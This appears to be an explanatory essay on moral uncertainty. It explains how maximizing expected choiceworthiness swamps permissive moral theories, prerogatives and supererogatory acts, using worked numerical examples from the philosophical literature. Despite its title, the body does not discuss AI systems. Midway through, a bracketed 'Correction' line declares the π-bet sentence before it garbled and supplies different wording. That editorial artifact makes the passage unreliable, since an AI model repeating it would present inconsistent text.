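# Why Permissive Moral Theories Are Swamped When an AI Maximizes Expected Choiceworthiness

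## Choosing when unsure which moral theory is true

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about which moral theory is true. A moral theory is a view about which acts morality requires, permits or forbids, and sometimes about how strongly. Someone can be morally uncertain while knowing all the facts. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord's *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) describes Alice, who has £20 and could spend it on a restaurant meal or on four bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. Even if she knows exactly what the nets would do, she may not know whether she must give the money away or is free to go out to dinner, because she doesn't know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are.

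Catholic theologians argued over a version of this problem in the seventeenth century. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, the Jansenists held that people should avoid any act with even a small probability of being wrong. The Jesuits were less strict, and some of them allowed an act if the principle permitting it was at least as probable as the principle forbidding it. Philosophers took up the question again late in the twentieth century, partly through the ethics of abortion, and have given it sustained attention since Ted Lockhart's book *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2000).

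The current debate centers on a rule from decision theory, maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC). *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty* (van de Poel, 2025) calls it a popular decision procedure. The agent (whoever has to choose) scores each act by every theory she finds at all credible, weights each score by how likely she thinks that theory is to be true, and chooses the act with the highest total. Awkwardly, theories that leave people free to choose among several acts tend to lose their influence on the total, even when the agent thinks one of them is probably true.

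### Credence, choiceworthiness and appropriateness

The agent's credence in a theory is her degree of belief in it, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). She can divide her credence among complete systems, such as utilitarianism, the view that people should bring about as much total welfare as possible. She can also divide it among answers to a narrower question, such as whether killing someone is morally equivalent to letting them die.

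Choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for an act according to a theory. Two theories can both imply that Alice should buy the nets but differ on how much worse the dinner would be. The dinner might be a minor lapse according to one theory and about as bad as walking past a drowning child according to the other.

The last term is appropriateness. MacAskill and colleagues count one act as more appropriate than another if a rational and morally conscientious person with the same options and beliefs would prefer it. An act is appropriate if no available act is more appropriate. They illustrate this with Jane, who is choosing between foie gras and a vegetarian risotto that she would enjoy equally. She thinks animal welfare probably has no moral value. The risotto is better on one view she takes seriously and worse on none, so it would be odd to order the foie gras, even if eating it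 is in fact all right. Whether an act is appropriate depends on all of the agent's credences together, whereas whether it is permitted is judged by a single moral theory.

### The formula and a worked example

MEC tells the agent to choose the option A with the greatest expected choiceworthiness, EC(A):

EC(A) = P(T₁) × C₁(A) + P(T₂) × C₂(A) + … + P(Tₙ) × Cₙ(A)

T₁ to Tₙ are the theories in which the agent has some credence. P(Tᵢ) is her credence in theory Tᵢ, and these credences add up to 1. Cᵢ(A) is a number representing the choiceworthiness of option A according to Tᵢ. EC(A) is the average of these numbers, weighted by her credence in each theory. If two options tie for the highest EC, both are appropriate.

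*Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty* (Makins 2025) gives the example of a lottery winner who wants to do some good with the money. On an impartial theory, she should give it to Malaria Consortium because it does the most to relieve suffering. On a family theory, she has special obligations to her relatives, and it would be slightly better to make them financially secure than to donate the money. She thinks the family theory is more likely to be true.

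| | Credence | Score for Malaria Consortium | Score for family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial theory | 0.4 | 1000 | 10 |
| Family theory | 0.6 | 40 | 60 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | | 424 | 40 |

The sum for Malaria Consortium is (0.4 × 1000) + (0.6 × 40) = 400 + 24 = 424. The sum for her family is (0.4 × 10) + (0.6 × 60) = 4 + 36 = 40. So under MEC she should give to the charity, although she thinks the theory that favors her family is probably true.

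The ranking depends on how far apart each theory puts the two options, weighted by the lottery winner's credence in that theory. The impartial theory puts them 990 points apart, which comes to 396 after weighting. The family theory puts them 20 points apart, or 12 after weighting. Adding a million to both of the family theory's scores would not change the ranking, since the gap would still be 20. Because the gaps are so unequal, the lottery winner would need to be more than 98 percent confident in the family theory before helping her relatives had the higher expected choiceworthiness.

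### What kind of numbers the formula needs

The sum makes sense only if the scores show how the gaps between options compare, as well as how the options rank. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) distinguishes ordinal scales, which give only a ranking, from interval scales, which also fix how the gaps compare. Stevens's example of an ordinal scale is the hardness scale for minerals. It shows which of two minerals is harder but not by how much, and any other numbers in the same order would do as well. Centigrade and Fahrenheit are interval scales. They have different zeros and different-sized degrees, but if one rise in temperature is twice another in Centigrade, it is also twice the other in Fahrenheit. Averages need an interval scale because they depend on the size of the gaps.

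Suppose the lottery winner could also split the money, and both theories ranked splitting second. She could not tell from the rankings alone whether splitting was nearly as good as the best option on each theory or barely better than the worst, and MEC's verdict on splitting depends on which is true. Some moral codes provide even less than a ranking. Makins points to the Ten Commandments, which forbid coveting and require keeping the Sabbath without assigning a number to either or ranking them.

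An interval scale for each theory is not enough, because each scale has its own arbitrary unit. Before adding the scores, the agent also needs a way to convert them into common units, and whether she can find one is a major dispute. MacAskill and colleagues defend plain MEC only where scores are measurable on an interval scale and comparable across theories.

### The analogy with uncertainty about facts

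Most of the case for MEC rests on an analogy with expected utility theory, the standard account of how to choose when unsure of the facts. In an example from Frank Jackson, a doctor named Jill has three drugs for a patient with a skin complaint. Drug A will relieve the complaint without curing it. One of drugs B and C is a complete cure and the other is fatal, but Jill can't tell which is which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy assigns utilities of 100 to a cure, 90 to relief and −100 to death. If B and C are equally likely to be the cure, each has an expected utility of (0.5 × 100) + (0.5 × −100) = 0, while drug A has an expected utility of 90. Jill should therefore prescribe A, even though she is certain that one of the other drugs would do better.

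Kaczmarek and Lloyd, who are critics of maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC), set out the argument for it in *Moral Uncertainty, Pure Justifiers, and Agent-Centred Options*. The first premise is that people should handle moral uncertainty the way they handle uncertainty about facts. The second is that the right way to handle uncertainty about facts is to maximize expected value. It follows that MEC is the right way to handle moral uncertainty.

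Nearly all the controversy is about the claim that moral and empirical uncertainty should be treated the same way. In its favor, nobody uses one decision theory for the weather and another for elections or the stock market, so it would be strange if moral questions alone needed their own. An obvious reply is that moral truths, unlike the weather, could not have been otherwise. But the same is true of mathematical truths, yet in an example from MacAskill and colleagues, someone who hasn't worked out the thousandth digit of π would be sensible to pay up to 10 cents for a bet that pays $1 if it is a 7.

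[Correction: the last sentence above is garbled. It should read: "MacAskill and colleagues, who use this example, add another that is harder to answer."]

Sophie is certain that she ought not to eat an animal that is a person, but she is unsure whether chickens are persons. She also can't tell whether her doubt is about facts (what chickens can experience) or about morality (what makes something a person). If the two kinds of doubt called for different rules, she might have to work hard to find out which kind she had before she could decide whether to eat chicken.

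The same reasoning applies when the doubt is plainly moral. MacAskill and Ord (2018), in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, imagine a doctor, Susan, with one vial of a drug and two dying patients: Anne, a human, and Charlotte, a chimpanzee. The whole vial would bring Anne to a welfare level of 50 or Charlotte to 100, and half each would bring both to 49. Susan thinks it equally likely that chimpanzee welfare counts for nothing and that it counts as much as human welfare. Giving everything to Anne scores 50 on either view. Giving everything to Charlotte scores 0 or 100, an average of 50. Splitting the drug scores 49 or 98, an average of 73.5, so it is the best option under MEC. Like Jill, Susan knows that her choice is not the best one, since another act scores higher on each view, but it avoids the risk of a terrible mistake.

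This sensitivity to stakes is much of MEC's appeal to its defenders. Drivers wear seatbelts even though they don't expect to crash, and Makins compares them to someone who thinks eating meat is probably fine but gives up a slightly tastier meal because there is a small chance that eating meat is seriously wrong. Under the simplest rival rule, My Favorite Theory, the agent follows whichever theory she finds most likely, whatever the stakes, so avoiding a 51 percent chance of a trivial wrong takes priority over avoiding a 49 percent chance of an atrocity.

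My Favorite Theory's verdict also depends on how the agent divides up theories. Suppose she has 60 percent credence in utilitarianism and 40 percent in a view that forbids killing one person to save ten. Under the rule, she should kill. If she then distinguishes two slightly different versions of utilitarianism and gives each 30 percent, she should not kill, even though both versions require it. MEC avoids this because two versions with the same scores together contribute as much as the single theory did.

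The analogy between factual and moral uncertainty has limits, some of which its defenders accept. MacAskill and Ord are open to giving bad outcomes extra weight when the facts are uncertain, and they think that if this is right, it should also apply to moral uncertainty. So their argument supports treating the two kinds of uncertainty alike more strongly than it supports the plain weighted sum. Other philosophers reject the whole project. Brian Weatherson holds that what people ought to do depends on the true moral principles, not on their beliefs about them. He thinks there is something fetishistic about wanting to do the right thing, whatever it turns out to be, instead of caring about the people and things that matter. This view seems hard to live by, since people can't look up which moral principles are true.

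### Maximizing and permissive theories

Both of the lottery winner's theories single out one recipient as the better choice, but many moral views are less directive. A maximizing theory permits only the best available act, or acts if several tie. The usual example is standard consequentialism, which judges acts by their results for everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives* explains that, on this view, it is wrong to spend an evening watching television if volunteering at the food bank would do more good, and wrong to volunteer there if delivering medical aid in Africa would do more good still. W. D. Ross, who was not a consequentialist, also thought that people must produce the most good they can whenever their separate duties not to kill, lie or break promises are not at stake.

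A permissive theory often permits several acts, including some that are not the best. One source of this freedom is a prerogative, a moral permission to do less than the best, usually to protect one's own interests or projects. Someone who stays home to watch television after a long week, knowing that the food bank could use her help, is relying on a prerogative. Samuel Scheffler, who made the idea prominent, suggested that people may give their own good more weight than anyone else's, perhaps up to ten times as much. With that multiplier, she may keep a benefit for herself unless giving it up would do others more than ten times as much good. Scheffler defended the permission on the ground that people care about their own projects out of proportion to the projects' impersonal value, which he thought morality should reflect.

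Permissive theories also allow for supererogatory acts, which are morally better than some permitted alternative but not required. The modern discussion began with J. O. Urmson's "Saints and Heroes" (1958) and with dramatic cases, such as a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supererogation* (2002) notes that wider definitions also include small favors. Covering a colleague's shift so that she can go to a concert would be one such favor, since it is kind but refusing would not be wrong. A strictly maximizing theory leaves no room for supererogatory acts because it forbids anything less than the best.

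Expected utility theory is a maximizing theory, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it doesn't seem to allow for an interesting notion of supererogation. MEC has the same structure. Suppose the lottery winner held a more permissive family theory, on which she may either help her relatives or give to the charity. MEC takes one number from each theory for each option, so she would have to convert that permission into two scores before she could combine the theory with any others.

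## Why a permissive theory drops out of the sum

Suppose the lottery winner's permissive family theory allows her either to help her relatives or to give to the charity, so she scores both acts at 60 on that theory. She is still 60 percent confident in it, so it adds 36 points to each act's total and doesn't affect which total is higher. The impartial theory therefore determines where the money goes, even though she thinks that theory is probably false.

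Philosophers dispute whether permission to choose either of two options should be translated into equal scores for both. But this is the most obvious translation, and it makes the problem easiest to see.

### The rule as a sum of differences

To compare two acts, A and B, subtract one total from the other:

EC(A) − EC(B) = P(T₁) × [C₁(A) − C₁(B)] + … + P(Tₙ) × [Cₙ(A) − Cₙ(B)]

Each bracket contains the gap between the two acts according to one theory. The gap is positive if A is better on that theory and negative if B is better. A is more appropriate than B if the gaps, weighted by credence, add up to more than zero. This is the same rule as before, rearranged. A theory whose gap is zero adds nothing to the sum, however high its credence.

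Suppose someone can either keep $500 or donate it. She has a credence of 0.9 in a permissive theory, on which both options are permissible and score 0. Her remaining credence of 0.1 is in a demanding theory, on which donating scores 10 and keeping the money scores 0.

| | Credence | Keep | Donate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive theory | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Demanding theory | 0.1 | 0 | 10 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | | 0 | 1 |

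Donating wins by 1 to 0. If she raises her credence in the permissive theory to 0.99, donating wins by 0.1, and at 0.999999 it wins by 0.00001. The margin shrinks but stays positive at any credence below 1, and under MEC only the order of the totals matters, so she has to donate. If she is completely certain of the permissive theory, the two acts tie and she may do either.

She would get the same ranking if she dropped the permissive theory and gave all her credence to the demanding one. So under MEC, someone who is 90 percent sure that she may keep her money should do the same thing as someone who is sure that she must give it away.

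When a permissive theory scores both options at zero, the other theories decide the result, much as ten voters choose the winner if the other ninety hand in blank ballots. That would be fair if the permissive theory had no implications for the $500, but it implies that the choice is up to her. Some philosophers think this kind of freedom is central to morality. Kaczmarek and Lloyd cite the view that it reflects people's standing as ends in themselves, who matter whether or not they serve the best consequences. Yet a choice between two identical banknotes, which has no moral interest, would also score zero for both options.

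The effect can favor selfishness as well as generosity. In *Does MITE Make Right?*, the philosopher Brian Hedden considers an agent who is nearly certain that donating her money is supererogatory and that saving it is permissible. (MITE, short for "maximize intertheoretic expectation", is his name for MEC.) She also has a very small credence in a mild form of egoism, on which saving is slightly better than donating. If the first theory scores the two acts equally, then under MEC she ought to save, however small her credence in egoism is. Hedden reasonably finds this implausible.

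With a third theory, the outcome can depend on small shifts in credence among views that the agent mostly rejects. Suppose she has 0.9 credence in the permissive theory, 0.02 in a demanding theory that favors donating by 10 points, and 0.08 in an egoist theory that favors keeping the money by 3 points. The weighted gaps are 0.20 for donating and 0.24 for keeping, so she should keep the money. If she moves 0.01 of her credence from egoism to the demanding theory, the gaps become 0.30 and 0.21, and she should donate.

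The stakes can be much higher than $500. Sung's *Supererogation, Suberogation, and Maximising Expected Choiceworthiness* uses the Burning Building case against the simple version of MEC. In this case, someone could rescue two people from a fire but would die doing so. She is highly confident that she may either go in or stay out, but she also has a small credence in act utilitarianism, which requires her to go in. If the first view gives both options equal scores, going in is the only appropriate option under MEC.

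The same arithmetic seems sensible in another of Sung's cases, which is like Susan's choice between the human and the chimpanzee except that half the vial would cure either patient. If animals have no moral value, splitting the drug is as good as giving it all to the human, and if they have the same value as humans, splitting it is better. So the drug should be split, which is surely right, since the human patient loses nothing. A gap of zero is a good way to represent a view on which the two acts are equally good, but it is much less clear that it should represent a prerogative to stay out of a burning building, which exists because the sacrifice is so large.

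### Swamping by stakes

In the original lottery case, the family theory was not indifferent, but it was outweighed because its gap in choiceworthiness between the options was much smaller than the other theory's. A short calculation gives the credence at which the recommendation switches from the option one theory favors to the option the other favors.

Suppose an agent has credence p in a theory on which A is better than B by a points. The rest of her credence, 1 − p, is in a theory on which B is better than A by b points. A has the higher expected choiceworthiness when

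p × a > (1 − p) × b

which rearranges to

p > b / (a + b)

For the lottery winner, a is 990 and b is 20, so the impartial theory determines the choice once her credence in it passes 20/1010, or about 2 percent. If the two gaps were equal, the threshold would be 50 percent, and MEC would give the same result as My Favorite Theory.

Jacob Ross, an early defender of this approach, used thresholds of this kind to explain what it means to compare stakes across theories at all. In a passage that Hedden quotes, a diner is choosing between a veal cutlet and a veggie wrap. She divides her credence between traditional morality and the theory of Peter Singer, who argues that animal suffering matters a great deal. Ross says that if the difference between the dishes is a hundred times as great on Singer's theory, she should order the wrap if and only if her credence in that theory exceeds 0.01. (The formula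 gives 1/101, which is close enough.)

MacAskill and colleagues make a rough estimate of this kind for another of Singer's conclusions, that people in rich countries must give much of their income to the very poor. They put the cost of saving a child's life at about $3,200. Most people would think it wrong to let a child drown to keep that money, and they think it would still be wrong if the money bought only a one-in-ten chance of saving the child. They are much less sure when the chance is one in a hundred. They infer that if Singer is right, giving matters at least ten times as much as keeping the money does if he is wrong, but perhaps less than a hundred times as much. So someone with at least 10 percent credence in Singer's conclusion should give, while someone with less than 1 percent may spend the money on herself.

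These thresholds are above zero only because MacAskill and colleagues count self-interest as a small reason to keep the money. Without that reason, b and the threshold are both zero, and any credence above zero in Singer's conclusion is enough.

The result can be absurd even when neither theory is indifferent. Hedden imagines a policy that would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion while halving average happiness. The policy is better according to totalism, which ranks outcomes by total happiness, but worse according to averagism, which ranks them by average happiness. If x is the current average, the policy adds 6 billion x to the total and takes half of x off the average. If these figures are used as the theories' choiceworthiness scores, the agent should adopt the policy as long as her credence in totalism is above about one in 12 billion.

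Hedden calls this result crazy, and it depends on an arbitrary choice of units. Multiplying all of averagism's scores by a large number would greatly change the threshold without changing how the theory ranks options. Similarly, if the lottery winner multiplied the original family theory's scores by 50, its gap would grow from 20 to 1,000, and the impartial theory would prevail only if she gave it more than 50 percent of her credence.

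That remedy doesn't help a permissive theory that scores the acts equally, because fifty times zero is still zero. This is the main practical difference between the two ways a theory can lose influence. More confidence in the theory or a better common scale can restore its influence if its stakes are small, but not if it scores the acts equally, unless the agent becomes certain of it.

### Swamping and fanaticism

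Philosophers use several words for these effects, and not always in the same way. Makins applies "swamping" to any case in which one theory's large differences outweigh the smaller differences of others. He points out that this is a drawback of MEC's sensitivity to stakes, which extends to theories the agent considers far-fetched. His definition fits the lottery winner, but it does not separate out cases in which the losing theory assigns no difference between the options. Hedden uses "swamp" for both kinds of case.

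The meaning of "fanaticism" is less settled. According to Makins, Ross uses "fanaticism" when the stakes are finite and "ultrafanaticism" when they are infinite, while MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord call the finite problem swamping and the infinite one fanaticism. But their book introduces fanaticism as the worry that tiny credences in theories with "huge amounts of value" might largely determine expected choiceworthiness, which covers finite cases too. Their main example, however, is infinite. Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie that mildly harms someone. He is 99 percent confident in utilitarianism, on which lying is better by 9.99 points. His other 1 percent is in an absolutist theory, on which lying is infinitely wrong. The weighted sum for lying is minus infinity, so maximizing expected choiceworthiness requires Doug to let the ten people die.

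Doug's case is the mirror image of the $500 case in the threshold formula, b/(a + b). The threshold is zero if b is zero, which happens when the probable theory ranks the options equally. It also approaches zero as a grows without limit, which happens when the improbable theory has unlimited stakes.

Infinite scores create another problem. Doug should presumably also have some credence in a view on which failing to save the ten is infinitely wrong, and then both of his options have a total of minus infinity. If an option might be infinitely right and might also be infinitely wrong, its total is undefined. Makins reasonably treats this as a separate problem from swamping. Swamping leads to a definite recommendation that seems wrong, whereas in these cases the agent gets no recommendation.

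Here, swamping means that one theory loses its influence because another assigns larger differences in choiceworthiness between the acts. It is swamping by indifference if the losing theory's difference is zero, and swamping by stakes if that difference is smaller but not zero. Fanaticism is a narrower term for cases where a theory with very low credence and very high stakes controls the decision.

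An example from Kaczmarek and Lloyd is fanatical in this sense but uses only finite values. An agent is 99.9 percent confident in a theory on which option G scores 10 and option H scores −100. She has 0.1 percent credence in a second theory, on which G scores 10 and H scores 1,000,000. The expected totals are 10 for G and 900.1 for H, so if she maximizes expected choiceworthiness, she should choose H, which she is almost sure is very bad. H has the higher total whenever her credence in the second theory is above about 0.011 percent, and her actual credence is roughly nine times that.

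The lottery winner's case is swamping but not fanaticism, because a credence of 0.4 is not low. Hedden's mild egoist theory isn't fanatical either. It can control the decision at a credence of one in a million, but it favors saving only slightly. A popular remedy for fanaticism is to cap every theory's scores. A cap might reduce the influence of the theory that favors H, but it would not affect the egoist theory, whose scores are already small.

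### Prohibitions survive and permissions do not

Few moral views are permissive about everything. The common-sense theory that lets people keep their $500 also forbids them to steal. Suppose a third option is to take another $500 from a colleague's wallet and donate that too. The demanding theory is purely consequentialist and scores this at 15, which is more than an honest donation but less than twice as much, because the colleague is worse off. The common-sense theory scores it at −100.

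| | Credence | Keep | Donate | Steal and donate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common-sense theory | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | −100 |
| Demanding theory | 0.1 | 0 | 10 | 15 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | | 0 | 1 | −88.5 |

Theft ranks last by a wide margin, so the common-sense prohibition holds. The common-sense permission to keep the money has no effect, although it comes from the same theory and so has the same credence. By the threshold formula, the ban on theft outweighs the demanding theory's preference for stealing as long as the agent has more than about 5 percent credence in common sense, but the permission would have no effect even at 95 percent.

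This happens because a prohibition enters the calculation as a difference in choiceworthiness between the forbidden act and its alternatives, while a permission adds no such difference. When a demanding theory is also under consideration, MEC therefore keeps the restrictions of common-sense morality but drops its freedoms. The result is stricter than common sense and sometimes stricter than the demanding theory too. Here the agent may not keep her own money, because the demanding theory forbids it, and may not steal for charity, because common sense forbids it.

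Restrictions from different theories can accumulate. Someone might divide her credence equally among ten theories, each of which forbids a different activity that the other nine permit. Each activity scores −10 on the theory that forbids it and 0 on the rest, so its expected score is −1, while avoiding it scores 0 on every theory. She must therefore avoid all ten activities, although she is 90 percent confident that each is permissible, and nine of them are permissible whichever theory is true.

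MEC is not quite as strict as the Jansenists' rule against doing anything that might be wrong. If the other nine theories each scored one of the activities at 2 instead of 0, its total would be (0.9 × 2) − (0.1 × 10) = 0.8, and she should go ahead. Only a positive reason to do something can outweigh the risk that it is wrong, no matter how sure she is that it is permitted. In Makins's example, the diner's belief that eating meat is probably acceptable makes the possible wrong count for less, but only the tastier meal counts in favor of eating it.

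Sung notices a similar effect on suberogatory acts, which are bad to do but not forbidden. Refusing a colleague a two-minute favor might be one. Most people who think such a refusal is permissible will have at least some doubt about it. If the scores include only moral reasons, MEC will often forbid the refusal because of that doubt. Ordinary morality permits people to be a little selfish or ungracious, and this version of MEC forbids most of that behavior.

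### Why ties rarely restore the choice

MEC permits more than one act when their totals are exactly equal. Kaczmarek and Lloyd object that freedom under MEC is therefore "only ever a matter of coincidence", however confident the agent is that morality leaves her free.

Two acts can tie in two ways. If every theory on the agent's list scores them equally, they tie whatever her credences are. For example, she may hand the charity either of two identical banknotes. But if even one theory scores one act higher, the acts tie only if another theory scores the other act higher and the differences, weighted by her credences, cancel exactly.

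The $500 case shows how fragile such a tie is. Suppose the agent can donate any whole number of dollars from 0 to 500, so she has 501 options. The permissive theory, in which she has credence 0.8, scores every option at 0. The demanding theory adds 0.02 to an option's score for each dollar donated, and an egoist theory subtracts 0.02. If she has credence 0.1 in each of these two theories, their contributions cancel and all 501 options are appropriate. If her credence in the demanding theory rises to 0.1001 and her credence in egoism falls to 0.0999, while her credence in the permissive theory stays at 0.8, the only appropriate option is to donate the full $500. An equal shift toward egoism would require her to keep everything.

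Finer scores make ties less likely. If two acts' totals could each be any whole number from 0 to 10, with every number equally likely, they would match one time in eleven. If the totals ran to two decimal places, they would match about one time in a thousand. On a continuous scale, the chance of a match would be zero. Adding options does little to preserve the agent's freedom to choose, since a tie between two acts leaves a choice only if no third act scores higher, and each new option with even slightly different effects might do so.

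A defender of MEC might reply that nobody has credences accurate to four decimal places. MacAskill and colleagues don't assume otherwise, and say that their arguments would work just as well with imprecise credences. Someone with imprecise credences often couldn't tell which of two acts had the higher total, and perhaps she could then choose either. But this freedom would come from the imprecision of her credences and would shrink as she thought harder about them. She also wouldn't have it when the permissive theory scored the acts equally and all her other theories favored the same act, because that act would have the higher total however imprecise her credences were. In the original $500 case, she needs to know only that her credence in the demanding theory is above zero.

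Even an exact tie would capture only part of the permissive theory's verdict that donating is supererogatory, meaning that she may keep the money but would do better to give it away. Under MEC, donating is no better than keeping the money if their totals are equal, and keeping the money is inappropriate if donating has the higher total.

Ross seems to have come to see this as a serious fault. In 2006 he used the effect to argue that people deciding what to do can disregard theories on which their options hardly differ. More recently, *Evaluative Uncertainty and Permissible Preference*, by Horton and Ross, lists three major problems with the dominant views about choosing under uncertainty about values, including that they are overly demanding and that they are incompatible with supererogation.

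## What a permission implies about choiceworthiness

The $500 example relied on the assumption that a theory scores two acts equally if it permits both. But a theory can permit both without scoring them equally. Someone can think that a sacrifice is optional and also think that the reasons for it are stronger than the reasons against it, or weaker, or too different to compare.

Kaczmarek and Lloyd go through these possibilities using a case they call Self Sacrifice. A runaway trolley is heading for five strangers, and a bystander can stop it only by putting her legs in its path. She would lose her legs. She is confident in a version of common-sense morality that permits her to make the sacrifice or to refuse. She also has some credence in a demanding theory on which letting the five die would be seriously wrong.

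Suppose her credence in the demanding theory is 0.2, and the sacrifice is 10 points better than refusing on that theory. That puts 0.2 × 10 = 2 points on the side of the sacrifice. The rest of her credence, 0.8, is in common sense. The table shows how MEC's verdict depends on the way common sense scores the sacrifice. (The 3 and the 5 are arbitrary.)

| Sacrifice compared with refusing, on common sense | Gap | Weighted balance | Appropriate under MEC |
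|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0 | 2 + 0 = 2 | Sacrifice only |
| Higher | 3 | 2 + 2.4 = 4.4 | Sacrifice only |
| Lower | −5 | 2 − 4 = −2 | Refusal only |
| Incomparable or on a par | No number | Undefined | No verdict |

The bystander is 80 percent confident that she has a choice, and on no row does she get one.

### Equal scores

MacAskill and colleagues favor equal scores. Through most of their book they call an act permissible only if no alternative is more choiceworthy, so two permissible acts must tie. They then need something other than choiceworthiness to explain why the sacrifice is the better act. On the type of account they describe as the most popular, the explanation is some further factor, such as that only the sacrifice deserves praise. On another type, the acts tie when all the bystander's reasons are counted, but the reasons that concern other people favor the sacrifice. MEC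 uses only the overall scores, so neither account gives defenders of MEC a reason to revise it.

But a tie within one theory is as easy to break as a tie between totals. Tarsney (2018) points out in *Rejecting Supererogationism* that strengthening or weakening the reasons on either side breaks it. Permissions are much less sensitive to such changes. If the bystander may refuse to give up her legs for five strangers, then presumably she may still refuse if the trolley is also about to break a sixth person's ankle. But if the two acts were tied before, the sacrifice now scores higher, so refusing is wrong.

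If a defender stipulated that permitted acts always tie, the scores would no longer measure the strength of the agent's reasons, which is what choiceworthiness is supposed to be. The sixth person's ankle gives the bystander a little more reason to stop the trolley, but the stipulated scores would not reflect it.

### A higher score for the sacrifice

Plausibly, the bystander has more reason to save five lives than to keep her legs, even if nobody could demand it of her. Tarsney defends the same view of most ordinary supererogatory acts. If someone gives five percent of her weekly pay to charity, people admire her without reservation and don't think her choice was morally good but foolish overall. Tarsney contrasts her with Ned and Maude Flanders of *The Simpsons*, who send a stranger off in Ned's best suit and promise to sleep on card tables if he ever wants their bedroom. Their generosity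 does look like a mistake, but it is very different from an ordinary donation.

This view has to explain why morality doesn't require the act if it is morally the best one available, which is the question *A Defense of the Cautionary Approach to Supererogation* starts from. Tarsney collects several answers. An act may only have to be good enough. Some reasons may justify an act without requiring it, an idea that leads to a different kind of decision rule. The reasons to help may be ones that people can satisfy on other occasions or are entitled to set aside. Urmson's own answer was the practical one that if moral codes required heroism, people would often fail to comply and would lose respect for moral requirements in general.

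All of these answers allow the sacrifice to have the higher score and still be optional, but MEC requires the option with the highest expected score. The sacrifice now scores higher on both of the bystander's theories, so she has to make it. This would be true even if she were certain of common sense, on which the sacrifice scores 3 points higher. Refusing would then be inappropriate under MEC even though she was certain that she was free to refuse. If common sense scored the two options equally, being certain of it would at least leave the choice to her.

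That result is the main reason for treating all permissible acts as equally choiceworthy from the moral point of view. Sung adopts equal scores for this reason, and MacAskill and colleagues call the result problematic. They also don't find the underlying account of supererogation particularly plausible. But they advise anyone who does hold it to give the sacrifice the higher score, because they take MEC to be about the strength of reasons. Such a person might then want a separate theory of what is permissible under uncertainty. In their earlier paper, MacAskill and Ord suggest that this theory could count many options as appropriate even if some were more appropriate than others. They leave the theory for others to develop, so we can't yet use it to determine whether the bystander may keep her legs.

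### A lower score for the sacrifice

The bystander also has prudential reasons, or reasons of self-interest, against the sacrifice. Losing her legs would be painful and would change the rest of her life. If choiceworthiness covers all her reasons, the prudential ones might outweigh the moral reasons for the sacrifice. The sacrifice would then have the lower score, even though morality permits it.

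Scoring the sacrifice lower has the advantage of letting common sense affect the result. If common sense scores the sacrifice 5 points below refusing, the threshold formula b/(a + b) gives 5/15, so the sacrifice has the higher total only if the bystander's credence in the demanding theory is above one third. With equal scores, any credence above zero was enough.

But this seems to misdescribe most supererogatory acts. It implies that the sacrifice is morally better but worse overall, so a clear-headed person would decide against it. Tarsney argues that this contradicts common sense, and he finds nobody in the literature who defends it as a general account of supererogation. The philosopher Douglas Portmore has come closest but disclaims the view. Tarsney allows exceptions, such as acts that harm the agent more than they help anyone else, but giving up two legs to save five lives is not one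 of them.

### Incomparable options and parity

Two options are incomparable if neither is better than the other and they aren't equally good. Ruth Chang has argued for a related possibility, which she calls parity, where two options can be compared even though neither is better and they aren't equally good. The usual sign of parity is that a small improvement to one option doesn't make it better than the other, although a large one would. MacAskill and colleagues borrow an example from Joseph Raz, about a person who could become a clarinetist or a philosopher. Becoming an outstanding clarinetist is better than becoming a mediocre philosopher, but if they would excel at both, there may be no answer to which is better.

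Parity fits the bystander's permission better than a tie does. Adding or removing one broken ankle doesn't change whether she may refuse, but putting a thousand people on the track might. MEC, however, requires a single number for each option's choiceworthiness. Kaczmarek and Lloyd note that two options on a par can't each be given such a number, so the standard version of MEC doesn't apply to them.

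MacAskill and colleagues sketch an extension that might. The agent considers every way of filling in the missing scores that respects the comparisons the theory does make. One act is more appropriate than another only if it has the higher expected choiceworthiness on all of these completions. Suppose the comparisons that common sense makes allow the sacrifice to be anywhere from 5 points worse than refusing to 5 points better. The bystander's balance then runs from 2 − 4 = −2 to 2 + 4 = 6. Neither act has the higher expected choiceworthiness on every completion, so neither is more appropriate and she may do either. If her credence in the demanding theory rose to 0.5, the balance would run from 2.5 to 7.5, and she would have to make the sacrifice. A permission ought to work roughly this way under uncertainty, lasting only while the agent is fairly confident of it.

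It works only because common sense limits the range. MacAskill and colleagues describe an agent who is 99.99 percent certain of utilitarianism and has the remaining 0.01 percent of her credence in a view on which nobody's welfare can be compared with anybody else's. She can save a hundred lives or cure a different person's headache. On one completion of the second view, curing the headache gets a trillion points, so saving the lives is not more appropriate than doing so. MacAskill and colleagues avoid this result by rescaling the completions before adding them to utilitarianism's scores, but the example shows how easily a tiny credence in incomparability can remove guidance the agent ought to have.

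Tarsney rejects both descriptions of supererogation. He argues that people compare moral with prudential reasons all the time, as when they judge that a drowning child matters more than a pair of shoes or that Ned Flanders has gone too far. Parity is harder for him to dismiss. He argues that it treats the two options symmetrically, while ordinary attitudes don't. People admire a colleague who gives more than she has to, but they don't think her a little imprudent or feel the same admiration for a colleague who gives only the minimum. This argument may put too much weight on admiration. People also admire a pianist who practices ten hours a day, without thinking that she had more reason to practice than to see her friends.

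### The objection that MEC demands too much

Philosophers have mostly debated scoring as part of the debate about demandingness. Singer's conclusion about poverty is the standard example. If the other theories score giving and not giving equally, the slightest credence in his conclusion is enough to require giving. Critics reply that no plausible rule could demand so much. Barry and Tomlin (2016) make this objection at length in *Moral Uncertainty and Permissibility* and propose assessing whole sets of options instead of single acts.

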